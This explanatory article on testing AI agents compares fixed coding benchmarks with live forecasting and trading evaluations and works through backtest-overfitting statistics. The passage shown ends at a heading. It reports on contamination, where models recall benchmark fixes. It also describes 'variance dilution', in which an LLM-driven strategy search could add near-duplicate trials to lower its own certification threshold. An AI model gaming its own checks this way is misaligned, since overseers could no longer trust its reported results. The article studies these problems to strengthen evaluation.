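# Testing AI agents on past tasks and on future events: benchmarks, backtests and live evaluation

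## Two ways to test an agent: on the past and on the future

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. This software, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, includes tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model. A test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so the same model can earn different scores in different harnesses.

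Developers have two basic ways to test how good an agent is. They can give it work that somebody has already done and compare its result with the known answer. A fixed set of such tasks is a retrospective benchmark. In a prospective, or live, evaluation, they instead make the agent commit to an answer or a trade before the outcome exists, then wait for the outcome.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as test datasets plus performance metrics that a research community takes to represent some task or ability and uses as a shared way to compare models. Each item in a test dataset pairs an input with the desired output, and the metric summarizes the model's success as a number. A leaderboard is a table that ranks systems by that number.

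Investors faced the same choice long before AI agents existed. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a backtest as a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. Investors can instead start running the strategy today, either with real money or by paper trading, which means trading at current market prices with simulated money.

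### One agent, two tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that became a standard test of coding agents after 2024. The tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how the builders made them. They collected proposed code changes from open-source Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that altered at least one test file. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it. Human engineers then removed tasks with vague descriptions or overly strict tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 remained.

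One of the 500 tasks concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Its login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username, and the project's programmers fixed this by making the function return early. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the fix itself or the tests. It edits the code, then the evaluator runs the tests, and the score is ready as soon as they finish. The task counts as solved only if all the tests pass, including those that check that nothing else has broken.

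The evaluator hides the answer only during the test, when many people already know it or could look it up, including Django's maintainers, the benchmark's builders and anyone who has browsed the public code. The model may also have seen it in training. When OpenAI gave its GPT-5.2 model the task's identifier and a fragment of the issue, the model reproduced the human-written fix, including the exact new condition in the code.

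Now the developer enters the same agent in ForecastBench. Every question in this benchmark is about a future event and has no known answer at the time of submission (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Every two weeks, the organisers publish 500 questions at midnight UTC, and entrants have until 23:59:59 UTC that day to submit their probabilities (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*). Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The other half come from datasets and concern, for instance, whether an economic series will be higher on a later date than it is now. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lists eight horizons for the dataset questions, from 7 days to 10 years.

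During that day the agent may use any information it can find, and neither the organisers nor its developer can tell it what will happen. The organisers begin resolving forecasts after 14 days, and a system enters the leaderboard after 50 days. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) submitted forecasts on 31 August 2026 and could score 229 questions by 16 September. It also ran further agents offline on the same questions and discarded every prediction that those agents finished after the deadline.

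An answer counts as not yet existing until it is published, even if the period it describes has ended. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives the example of asking on 1 July 2026 whether the first official estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The quarter is over by then, but the Office for National Statistics does not publish its estimate until 13 August. A few insiders may know the answers to some such questions early, as a company's accountants do before an earnings release, but an agent reading public sources cannot.

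### The designs in between, and beyond

An agent that answers the growth question on 1 July makes a live forecast. Wang and colleagues instead asked agents the same question after the figure was released, giving them search tools meant to return only material published before 1 July. This is a replay, a backtest of a forecasting agent that shows it only information from before a chosen past date. A replay yields a score immediately, but the answer is already public, so it has to be kept from the agent. Filters can screen the search results but can't remove what the model learned in training, so the chosen date has to fall after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

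Coding tests also have a design halfway between testing on the past and testing on the future. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-bench Live and SWE-rebench, which keep adding issues newer than the models under test. Fixes for these issues already exist, but they are too recent to have been in those models' training data. This protection lasts until developers train the next models.

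At the other end, an agent can be tested by having it trade. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, write that a paper portfolio guards against hindsight and an undisclosed change of model partway through if its owner commits to it in advance. It does not show whether real orders would have been filled at the assumed prices. An audited account with real capital settles that, but only for the amount and period observed.

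| Design | When the answer comes into existence | Who could have seen it before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Before the test, often by years | Anyone, and the model during training |
| Regularly refreshed benchmark | Before the test, but after the tested models' training | The public, and the agent if it can search the web |
| Historical replay | After the chosen past date, before the test | The public, and the agent if its training runs past that date or the search filter leaks |
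| Live forecasts or paper trading | After the agent commits itself | Nobody, apart from insiders on some questions |
| Real money | After the agent commits itself, and partly because of its own trades | Nobody, apart from insiders |

The answer gets harder to leak with each row down the table. The rows are not a ranking of quality, and Zhu and Cai warn against reading their own, longer list of designs that way. For example, a live trading record can be genuine even though its owner picked it out of fifty records.

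### Scoring a forecast and scoring a trade

A coding task ends in pass or fail. A probability needs another kind of mark, and the usual one is the Brier score: the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N forecasts *p* with outcomes *y*,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25.

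The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, scored ten real forecasts of rain, for days of which three were rainy. (He added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scores are double the modern ones used here.) A forecaster who knows only how often it rains says 0.3 every time. The gap is 0.7 on the three rainy days and 0.3 on the seven dry ones, so the score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. A forecaster who always says rain is impossible is right on seven days out of ten but scores 0.30, which is worse. The real forecasts scored 0.095.

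The Brier score penalizes false certainty by design. If someone believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*, so reporting their actual belief minimizes their expected score. Some leaderboards convert the score to a scale on which higher is better. The Brier Index that Wang and colleagues use is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which turns the constant 0.5 forecast into 50 and Brier's ten rain forecasts into about 69. ForecastBench now reports a version adjusted for question difficulty, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes its results.

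A common measure of trading performance is the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe developed in 1966. It is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. If a strategy returns an average of 10% a year with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and safe government bills pay 4%, its Sharpe ratio is (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5. A rival that averages 16% with a standard deviation of 30 points makes more money but has a ratio of only (16 − 4) / 30 = 0.4, because its owner bears more risk for each point of extra return. The ratio also depends on the period over which returns are measured. Multiplying a monthly ratio by √12, about 3.5, makes it comparable with a yearly one, assuming the monthly returns are independent of each other.

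### Three ways a past score can mislead

The most obvious danger is contamination, in which test answers, or information that gives them away, reach the agent through training data or search. In another Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly call for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1, which gave it a clue to what the hidden tests would check. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged to be almost impossible. Chen and colleagues had human experts reveal the issue texts bit by bit to models that had no access to the code, and found clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the 500 tasks for every model they tested. Much of this recall was partial, such as the name of an affected file, so the figure is not the share of tasks solved from memory.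 Models recalled the actual repair or details of the tests on more than 18% of the tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

A score can also be too high with no leak at all, because it was the luckiest of many. Imagine ten agents that each have a 70% chance of solving any given task. On 500 tasks their scores will typically stray from 70% by about two percentage points, and whichever agent comes out on top will very probably show more than 70%. This upward error is selection bias. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes the point that it persists even when the models are uncontaminated and each takes the test only once, since sorting a leaderboard selects favourable noise along with ability. The size of the error depends on the number of trials, a trial being one strategy, model variant or configuration that somebody scored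 before choosing the best. (Anthropic uses the same word for a single attempt at a task, which is a different thing.)

Even a clean, fairly chosen score can mislead if the tasks differ from what the agent will later do. Every task in SWE-bench Verified began as a bug that somebody reported, fixed in public and covered with a test, but plenty of programming work has no such history. The grading can also be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a helper function by a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution with a differently named function fails. Errors like this make the benchmark understate ability. In trading, the error is usually to overstate it, because a correct prediction about a share price earns nothing if fees and the effect of the agent's own orders on the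 price cancel out the gain.

These errors need separate remedies. *SOTA or Luck?* notes that correcting a leaderboard for luck does not show that its metric measures the right thing. A test for leaked answers also does not show how many variants a developer tried. A live test rules out leaked answers by design, but luck can still affect which results get published, because somebody still sorts them and publishes the top ones. Its forecasting questions also may not resemble the decisions that people want help with.

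### Why finance is a useful comparison

Selection bias is worst where true differences are small, tests are easy to run and people run many of them. Investment research is an extreme case. Its signals are weak, and competition weakens them further, because traders who find a profitable pattern exploit it until it disappears. If yearly returns follow a normal distribution, the strategy above with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 does worse than government bills in about three years out of ten, even though nothing is wrong with it.

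Simulations are very easy to run. Bailey and colleagues give the example of one of the simplest trading rules, which compares a short and a long moving average of a price to detect a change of trend. Even this rule has at least five adjustable settings, and across thousands of securities there are billions of possible combinations. A conventional significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the researcher applies it exactly once, but researchers almost never report how many trials they ran before the backtest they publish.

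Scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built an online program that demonstrates this. It generates a series of random returns, then searches for the most profitable monthly calendar of days to hold the security and days to bet against it. Within a few hundred attempts, it finds highly profitable calendars, even though the returns are pure noise. The profits appear in-sample, on the data used to choose the calendar, but disappear out-of-sample, on data that played no part in the choice. Problems like this led researchers in finance to develop statistics for how much of a winning backtest is luck, and the same statistics can be applied to AI leaderboards.

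The comparison with investors fits some AI tests better than others. Anthropic reports that coding agents went from 40% to above 80% on SWE-bench Verified in a single year, and luck on 500 tasks cannot produce a jump of that size. Luck is harder to rule out near the top of the leaderboard. OpenAI reports that the best score rose only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and neighbouring agents may differ by less than that. The comparison fits forecasting and trading agents much better. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, even the best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a constant 0.5 forecast.

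Backtests in finance also had a mild form of leakage. Bailey and colleagues object to the common practice of setting aside part of the historical data for a final check, partly because any seasoned researcher remembers how markets behaved in those years and may build that memory into the strategy without noticing. A language model, unlike a moving-average rule, may itself have been trained on thousands of articles about 2008. Zhu and Cai therefore insist that "out of sample" does not mean free of later information, since researchers can hold a period back when choosing a strategy even though the model's training data already covers how that period ended.

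## How lucky the best of many backtests is expected to be

Suppose a researcher backtests several strategies with no skill, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and reports the highest measured ratio. The measured ratios will still scatter around zero, because a few years of returns always contain some luck. How high the highest is likely to be depends on how widely the ratios scatter and how many strategies the researcher tried.

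### The expected maximum

If returns are independent and normally distributed and the true Sharpe ratio is zero, the ratio measured over *T* periods has a standard error of about 1/√*T*. Annualizing the ratio multiplies both it and its standard error by the square root of the number of periods in a year, so the standard error becomes about 1/√*y*, where *y* is the number of years of data. One year of data therefore gives a standard error of about 1, whether the returns are daily or monthly.

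Measured in standard errors, each skill-less strategy is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and the researcher reports the largest of N draws. For large N, the distribution of the largest draw approaches a known shape, the Gumbel distribution, with a location and a scale. Write Z for the inverse normal distribution function, so that a single draw stays below Z(0.9) with probability 0.9. The location is then Z(1 − 1/N), the level that a single draw exceeds once in N times. One scale unit higher lies Z(1 − 1/(N*e*)), where *e* is about 2.718. The mean of a Gumbel distribution is *g* ≈ 0.577 scale units above its location (*g* is the Euler–Mascheroni constant), which gives the approximation used by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*:

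E[max] ≈ (1 − *g*) × Z(1 − 1/N) + *g* × Z(1 − 1/(N*e*))

For ten strategies, Z(0.9) is 1.28 and Z(0.963) is 1.79, so the expected best is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57. With one year of data, a researcher who tries ten worthless strategies can therefore expect to find one with an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.57. With other amounts of data, the result must be multiplied by the spread of the Sharpe estimates. The approximation is slightly high. For 100 strategies without skill, it gives 2.53, while *Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, a blog post that implements these formulas in code, reports an average best of 2.50 in simulations.

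*Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer search for profitable trading days in random prices. The best strategy it found had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 in-sample and −0.18 out-of-sample.

### How long the backtest has to be

Sharpe ratios vary less by chance in a longer backtest, so more strategies can be tried before the best is expected to reach a given ratio by luck. With *y* years of data, the best of N strategies with no skill has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of E[max]/√*y*. For 45 strategies, E[max] is 2.24, so with five years of data the expected best is 2.24/√5, or 1.0.

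Solving for *y* gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. To keep the expected best of N skill-less strategies down to some level S, the researcher needs

*y* ≈ (E[max] / S)² years.

| Skill-less strategies tried | Expected best, in standard errors | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio on five years of data | Years needed to keep the expected best at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
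| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

The expected luck of the best backtest grows quickly over the first few dozen trials and slowly after that, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of trials. Moderately limiting the number of trials doesn't remove the problem, since ten trials already produce almost a third as much expected luck as a million.

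When 45 independent strategies with no skill are tested on five years of data, the expected maximum Sharpe ratio is 1.0. This is an average over many such searches, and the chance that a single search finds at least one ratio above 1.0 is about 44%. That chance reaches 95% at around 235 strategies. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 independent configurations on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a Sharpe ratio of 1. Their paper also points out that a backtest longer than the minimum length can still be overfit.

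### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The minimum length is a rule of thumb for planning a search. To judge a particular winner, an investor also needs to know how precisely the backtest measured its Sharpe ratio, and that depends on the shape of its returns. Let SR be the measured ratio per period (per day, if the returns are daily). Its standard error is

SE = √[ (1 − *s* × SR + (*k* − 1)/4 × SR²) / (T − 1) ]

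Here *s* is the skewness of the returns and *k* their kurtosis. Skewness is negative when a strategy earns small, steady gains and occasionally takes a large loss, as an insurer does. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and is 3 for a normal distribution. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the standard error of a positive Sharpe ratio, because a few good years may not yet include the large loss. The formula assumes that returns are independent over time, but in real markets calm and turbulent days come in clusters. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for that case.

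The next step turns the measured ratio into a probability. The probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, compares the measured ratio with a chosen benchmark SR*:

PSR(SR*) = Φ( (SR − SR*) / SE )

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For a single strategy that nobody selected, the natural benchmark is zero. For the best of N, Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, raise the benchmark to the level that luck alone would be expected to reach:

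SR₀ = (standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials) × E[max]

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is PSR(SR₀), the probability that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of SR₀ would have a lower measured ratio than the selected strategy.

The example strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily returns, or 1,260 days. We assume that the trials differ only by luck, so their annual ratios have a standard deviation of 1/√5, about 0.45. In the last column of the table, the strategy's returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, the values in the blog post's example.

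| Trials | Threshold (annual) | DSR, normal returns | DSR, skewed returns with fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 96% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 54% | 53% |

The backtest is the same in every row. If the researcher tried only this strategy, the evidence for it is excellent, but if it was the best of 1,000, its ratio barely exceeds what luck alone would be expected to produce. With ten trials, whether it passes a conventional 95% test depends on the shape of the return distribution.

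The spread of the ratios across trials matters as much as the number of trials. In the blog post's example, the best of 100 trials has an annual ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, and the variance of the 100 ratios is 0.5. This gives the strategy a DSR of 90%. Luck alone would produce a variance of only about 0.2, which would raise the strategy's DSR to 99%.

The blog post wrongly interprets its 90% as a 90% chance that the strategy has a positive Sharpe ratio. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing a p-value with the probability that an investment works among five frequent errors. The 94% in the table means that a strategy whose true ratio equalled the threshold of 0.70 would show less than 1.5 in 94% of backtests of this length. The DSR compares the strategy's ratio with that threshold, not with zero. Ten independent strategies with no skill and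 normal returns have a 0.4% chance of producing a ratio of 1.5 or more in five years, so the evidence that the winner has some skill is stronger than a DSR of 96% suggests. For 1,000 such strategies the chance is 33%, and a DSR near 50% leaves open whether the strategy has any skill.

The DSR also doesn't estimate how good the winner really is. Subtracting the expected luck from the winner's ratio gives the right estimate only if all the strategies are equally good. *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) compared this subtraction with several alternatives in simulations of 10, 100 and 1,000 strategies over two to eight years. When the true ratios followed a normal distribution, subtraction gave estimates that were too low on average, and the James–Stein estimator did best. It moves the winner's ratio towards the average of all the strategies, and moves it further when noise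 explains more of the spread. If the ratios vary no more than noise would make them, the winner's estimate falls to the average. If their variance is twice that of the noise, it falls about halfway, so a winner at 1.5 in a field averaging 0.1 would get an estimate of 0.8. James–Stein did somewhat worse than subtraction when the true ratios took only two values, one good and one bad, and Pav cautions that the simulated cases may not represent real searches.

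### Bootstrap tests for correlated strategies

All these thresholds assume independent trials, but a researcher who tests a 50-day moving average will probably also test a 51-day one, and the two will hold almost the same positions. White's Reality Check (*A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, 2000) handles such overlap without a formula for the maximum. For each period, White takes the difference in performance between each strategy and a benchmark, such as holding the market. The null hypothesis is that no strategy has a true advantage over the benchmark. The test statistic is the largest average advantage of any strategy, multiplied by the square root of the number of periods.

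To find how large this statistic would be by luck, White resamples the history:

1. A program picks a random day and copies a run of consecutive days of random length. It repeats this until it has an artificial history as long as the real one. Copying runs of days preserves short-term dependence in the returns.
2. It uses the same days for every strategy, so strategies that rose and fell together still do.
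3. It calculates each strategy's average advantage in the artificial history and subtracts the advantage that the strategy had in the real one. What remains is noise around zero.
4. It records the largest remainder and starts again.

The p-value is the share of artificial maxima that are at least as large as the real one. Adding a near-duplicate strategy hardly changes the maximum, so nobody has to estimate how many independent strategies there were. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) used the method to judge technical trading rules against the full set of rules they came from.

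Step 3 assumes that every strategy has a true advantage of zero, even one that lost heavily. The noise from poor strategies then raises the artificial maxima, and adding enough of them can keep the test from detecting a good strategy. Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability divides each strategy's advantage by its standard error and re-centres the null distribution so that clearly inferior strategies no longer raise the threshold. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) notes that this gives the test more power to detect real skill. The same paper warns that a strategy can pass every such correction and still show a materially different Sharpe ratio in different backtesting software.

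Both tests need the full return history of every strategy, including the discarded ones. They also need a lot of computing. Pav (2019), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, judged that they do not scale to hundreds or thousands of strategies, whereas simple corrections based on the number of strategies can handle millions. White adds that a researcher who wants to account for other people's searches of the same data needs their results too.

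### Higher thresholds for everyone

Nobody has those results for academic finance as a whole, where hundreds of papers have proposed factors (characteristics of companies or markets that supposedly predict returns). Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *...and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argue that after so much searching, the usual test of a t-ratio above 2.0 no longer makes statistical or economic sense. They propose requiring a t-ratio above 3.0 for new factors.

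The t-ratio equals the annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years of data, as Harvey and Liu explain in *Backtesting* (2015). With five years of data, a t-ratio of 2.0 corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.89, and a t-ratio of 3.0 corresponds to 1.34. The expected-maximum formula gives a t-ratio of about 3.0 for the best of 400 independent trials with no skill.

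*What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?* (Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao, 2026) arrives at a hurdle of at least 3.0 without assuming anything about how many tests researchers have run, including those they never published. A fixed hurdle is easy to apply to someone else's result, but it does not rise with the number of tests, so a program that tests a million variants will clear 3.0 many times by luck.

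### How many trials were there?

The DSR in the worked example ranges from 99.8% to 53% depending on the number of trials, which researchers rarely disclose. Undisclosed trials make the threshold too low.

Correlation between strategies, by contrast, lowers the expected maximum. In a simple model that Pav used in 2019, every pair of strategies has the same correlation ρ, and the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 45 strategies without skill and with ρ = 0.75, the expected best on five years of data is 0.5 instead of 1.0, about the same as for four or five independent strategies. Entering N = 45 in the formula would then be far too harsh. But "effective number of trials" has no single definition. A formula from survey sampling, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), gives 1.3 for the same 45 strategies.

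Several papers from 2026 deal with correlated trials or incomplete records in different ways. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) estimates an effective number of trials from the eigenvalues of the parameter settings tried, so that similar settings count as less than one trial each. *VST* (2026) selected the best 20 of 852 correlated portfolios, used the full 852 to set the threshold, and describes the result as an upper bound. It could not calculate a complete DSR because it had stored only summary Sharpe ratios, without the returns needed for skewness and kurtosis. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) estimated the spread across trials from the seven variants that could still be rerun, though its documented trials also varied in other ways. When the trial history is incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026) reports only statistics conditional on the strategies in the study. This is probably the most honest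 choice, because a DSR based on an invented number of trials looks more precise than it is.

Even when every trial is recorded, a test may be unable to detect a good strategy. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged 545 trials and had 139 days of test data, which put the threshold at a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 a year assuming 252 trading days. Its strategies all fell far below that, and a good strategy would probably have fallen short too.

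The alternative is to commit to one strategy before the data exist. Bailey and colleagues praise David Leinweber and his co-author Sisk for presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results on the next six months of data. Only one strategy is tested on those data, so the threshold is zero, but six months is a short record.

### A search that corrects itself

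A language model can now search for strategies by itself. It proposes a strategy, backtests it and revises it based on the result, and may repeat this a hundred times in an hour. But software can log every trial, which solves the problem of disclosure. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), Eray Gençay, an independent researcher, used N and the spread from such a log to deflate the winners' results after the search had ended. No discovered strategy kept its apparent edge.

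*Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) applies the correction during the search. After each backtest, the program recalculates the luck threshold from the trials so far. It certifies a strategy only if the strategy's Sharpe ratio clears the threshold both when first tested and at the end of the search. The study ran 53 searches with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, most with a limit of 100 candidates. The main searches selected a strategy using data on 453 US stocks from 2017 to 2021, and the study then tested that strategy on data from 2022 to 2025.

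All 16 searches without the threshold reported a strategy. Of the 37 with it, 36 reported that nothing could be certified. On the later data, the 95% confidence interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero, which did not contradict these 36 results. This included the single certified strategy, whose ratio was 0.58 with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. A further rule stopped the search once the threshold had stayed at or above the best result for three trials in a row. Searches with this rule ended after eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10 each instead of $1.80.

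A threshold inside the loop can be gamed, however. The threshold is the spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios multiplied by E[max]. Adding a trial that scores close to the average raises N, which raises E[max] a little, but it shrinks the spread by more. If a search has run 30 trials and adds 30 that score exactly the average, E[max] rises by 13% while the spread falls by 30%. The threshold then drops by about a fifth, and a strategy that failed before may now pass. Gençay calls this variance dilution.

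Gençay inserted 30 near-duplicate, near-average candidates into 12 recorded searches, and the threshold fell by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. It fell by only 0.05 when the variance had a minimum value, fixed in advance from earlier searches. A threshold that can never go down avoids this problem but is stricter.

This attack was scripted, and the evidence that a model would do the same on its own is weak. When GPT-4.1 could see a threshold that could fall, 69% of its candidates were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 64% when the threshold could not fall and 65% when it saw only the raw results. Each figure is the median of three runs, and Gençay does not claim that the differences are significant.

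The duplicates also make it harder to decide how many trials to count. About 100 trials in these searches amounted to only six to eight independent streams of returns by an eigenvalue measure, and a threshold based on an effective count would have been 0.19 to 0.36 lower. Gençay still used the full count during the search because an agent could manipulate an effective count even more easily. Adding many duplicates would reduce both the spread and the effective count.

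The study could not measure how many good strategies this strict threshold would reject, because none of its data contained a planted strategy with a known edge. The confidence intervals typically extended about 0.9 either side of the estimated Sharpe ratio, so even a ratio that most investors would be glad to have could be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

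## Estimating whether the chosen winner is overfit

The deflated Sharpe ratio compares the winner's score with the score a formula predicts from luck. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) comes from a more direct check: choosing the best strategy on one half of the history and seeing how it ranks on the other half. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, by Bailey and colleagues, defines the PBO as the probability that the in-sample winner ranks below the median of all the strategies out-of-sample.

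The PBO evaluates the method used to select a strategy, not the strategy itself. If a researcher tries 100 settings of a moving-average rule and keeps the one with the highest Sharpe ratio, the PBO measures how well "keep the highest Sharpe ratio" works for those 100 settings. A single strategy with no alternatives has no PBO, as *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) points out. If picking the winner works no better than picking a strategy at random, the PBO is about 50%. Bailey and colleagues suggest that investors reject a backtest if its PBO is above the conventional limit of 5%.

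### Every way of cutting the history in half

To estimate the PBO, Bailey and colleagues use a procedure called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV):

1. The researcher puts the returns in a table with one row per period and one column for each of the N strategies tried. All columns must cover the same periods.
2. She cuts the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks of equal length.
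3. She lists every way of choosing half of the blocks. The chosen blocks are the in-sample half and the others are the out-of-sample half. Sixteen blocks give 12,870 splits.
4. For each split, she calculates every strategy's performance in-sample and picks the best. She can use the Sharpe ratio or any other measure that works on part of the data.
5. She ranks the winner among all N strategies out-of-sample, from 1 for the worst to N for the best, and divides by N + 1. This gives a relative rank ω between 0 and 1.
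6. She converts ω into a logit, λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is negative below the median and positive above it.
7. The PBO is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

Only the sign of the logit matters for the PBO. Its size is useful for plotting how consistently the winners hold up.

The following example has four strategies and four one-year blocks. The numbers are returns in percentage points, and performance is their sum.

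| Year | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 6 | 1 |

Four blocks allow six splits:

| In-sample years | Winner and its return | Out-of-sample years | Returns of A, B, C, D out-of-sample | Winner's place | ω | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A, 10 | 3, 4 | 1, 5, 3, 4 | 4th | 0.2 | −1.39 |
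| 1, 3 | A, 8 | 2, 4 | 3, 5, 7, −5 | 3rd | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 1, 4 | A, 11 | 2, 3 | 0, 6, 4, 3 | 4th | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 2, 3 | B, 6 | 1, 4 | 11, 4, 2, −2 | 2nd | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 2, 4 | C, 7 | 1, 3 | 8, 5, −1, 6 | 4th | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 3, 4 | B, 5 | 1, 2 | 10, 5, 3, −3 | 2nd | 0.6 | 0.41 |

The winner ranks below the median out-of-sample in four of the six splits, so the PBO is 67%. The researcher would choose A based on all four years, but its lead comes from a single year. A wins whenever that year is in-sample, and then does worse than most of its rivals out-of-sample.

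For real data, Bailey and colleagues consider 16 blocks reasonable in most cases. With four years of daily returns, each block covers three months, which keeps short-term patterns intact. More blocks give more splits but break up longer patterns.

### Why not just hold some data back?

The usual alternative is a holdout, a part of the history that the researcher reserves for a final check. Bailey and colleagues have five objections. If the data are public, the researcher has quite likely used the reserved part already. Even if she hasn't, she remembers what markets did in those years. A short history leaves both parts too small, and different holdouts may then support opposite conclusions. They cite advice against holdouts with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. Even with a longer history, a conclusive holdout uses up a lot of data. Taking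 it from the end removes the most recent and often most representative years from development, while taking it from the beginning tests the strategy on the least representative ones.

The last objection is that a holdout test doesn't account for the number of strategies tried. If 100 strategies without skill are tested on the same holdout, about five will pass at the 5% level.

CSCV addresses the last three objections because it uses every block for both choosing and testing, makes the two halves equally long, and includes all the strategies in the table. It doesn't address the first two, since if a researcher designed her strategies with 2008 in mind, her knowledge of that year affects every split.

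### How the PBO behaves on artificial data

Bailey and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated strategies. They gave all but one an annual Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole period and varied the ratio of the other.

| Sharpe ratio of the odd one out | PBO with 100 strategies, 1,000 days | PBO with 200 strategies, 1,000 days | PBO with 100 strategies, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
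| 1 | 70–80% | 75–85% | 40–50% |
| 2 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 0–4% |

The PBO falls when one strategy is clearly better or the history is longer, and rises with the number of strategies. It somewhat overstates the risk that the researcher's actual choice is overfit, because she chose using the full history, while each split uses only half of it to choose a strategy.

A second experiment was another search for profitable trading days in random prices, this time among 8,800 monthly rules that differed in entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction of the bet. Over 1,000 days, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and the PBO was 55%. The search was then repeated on new prices generated with higher returns in the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.54, but the PBO was just 13%. So the PBO distinguished a real pattern from a lucky one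 when the two backtests looked similar.

### What the PBO can't tell an investor

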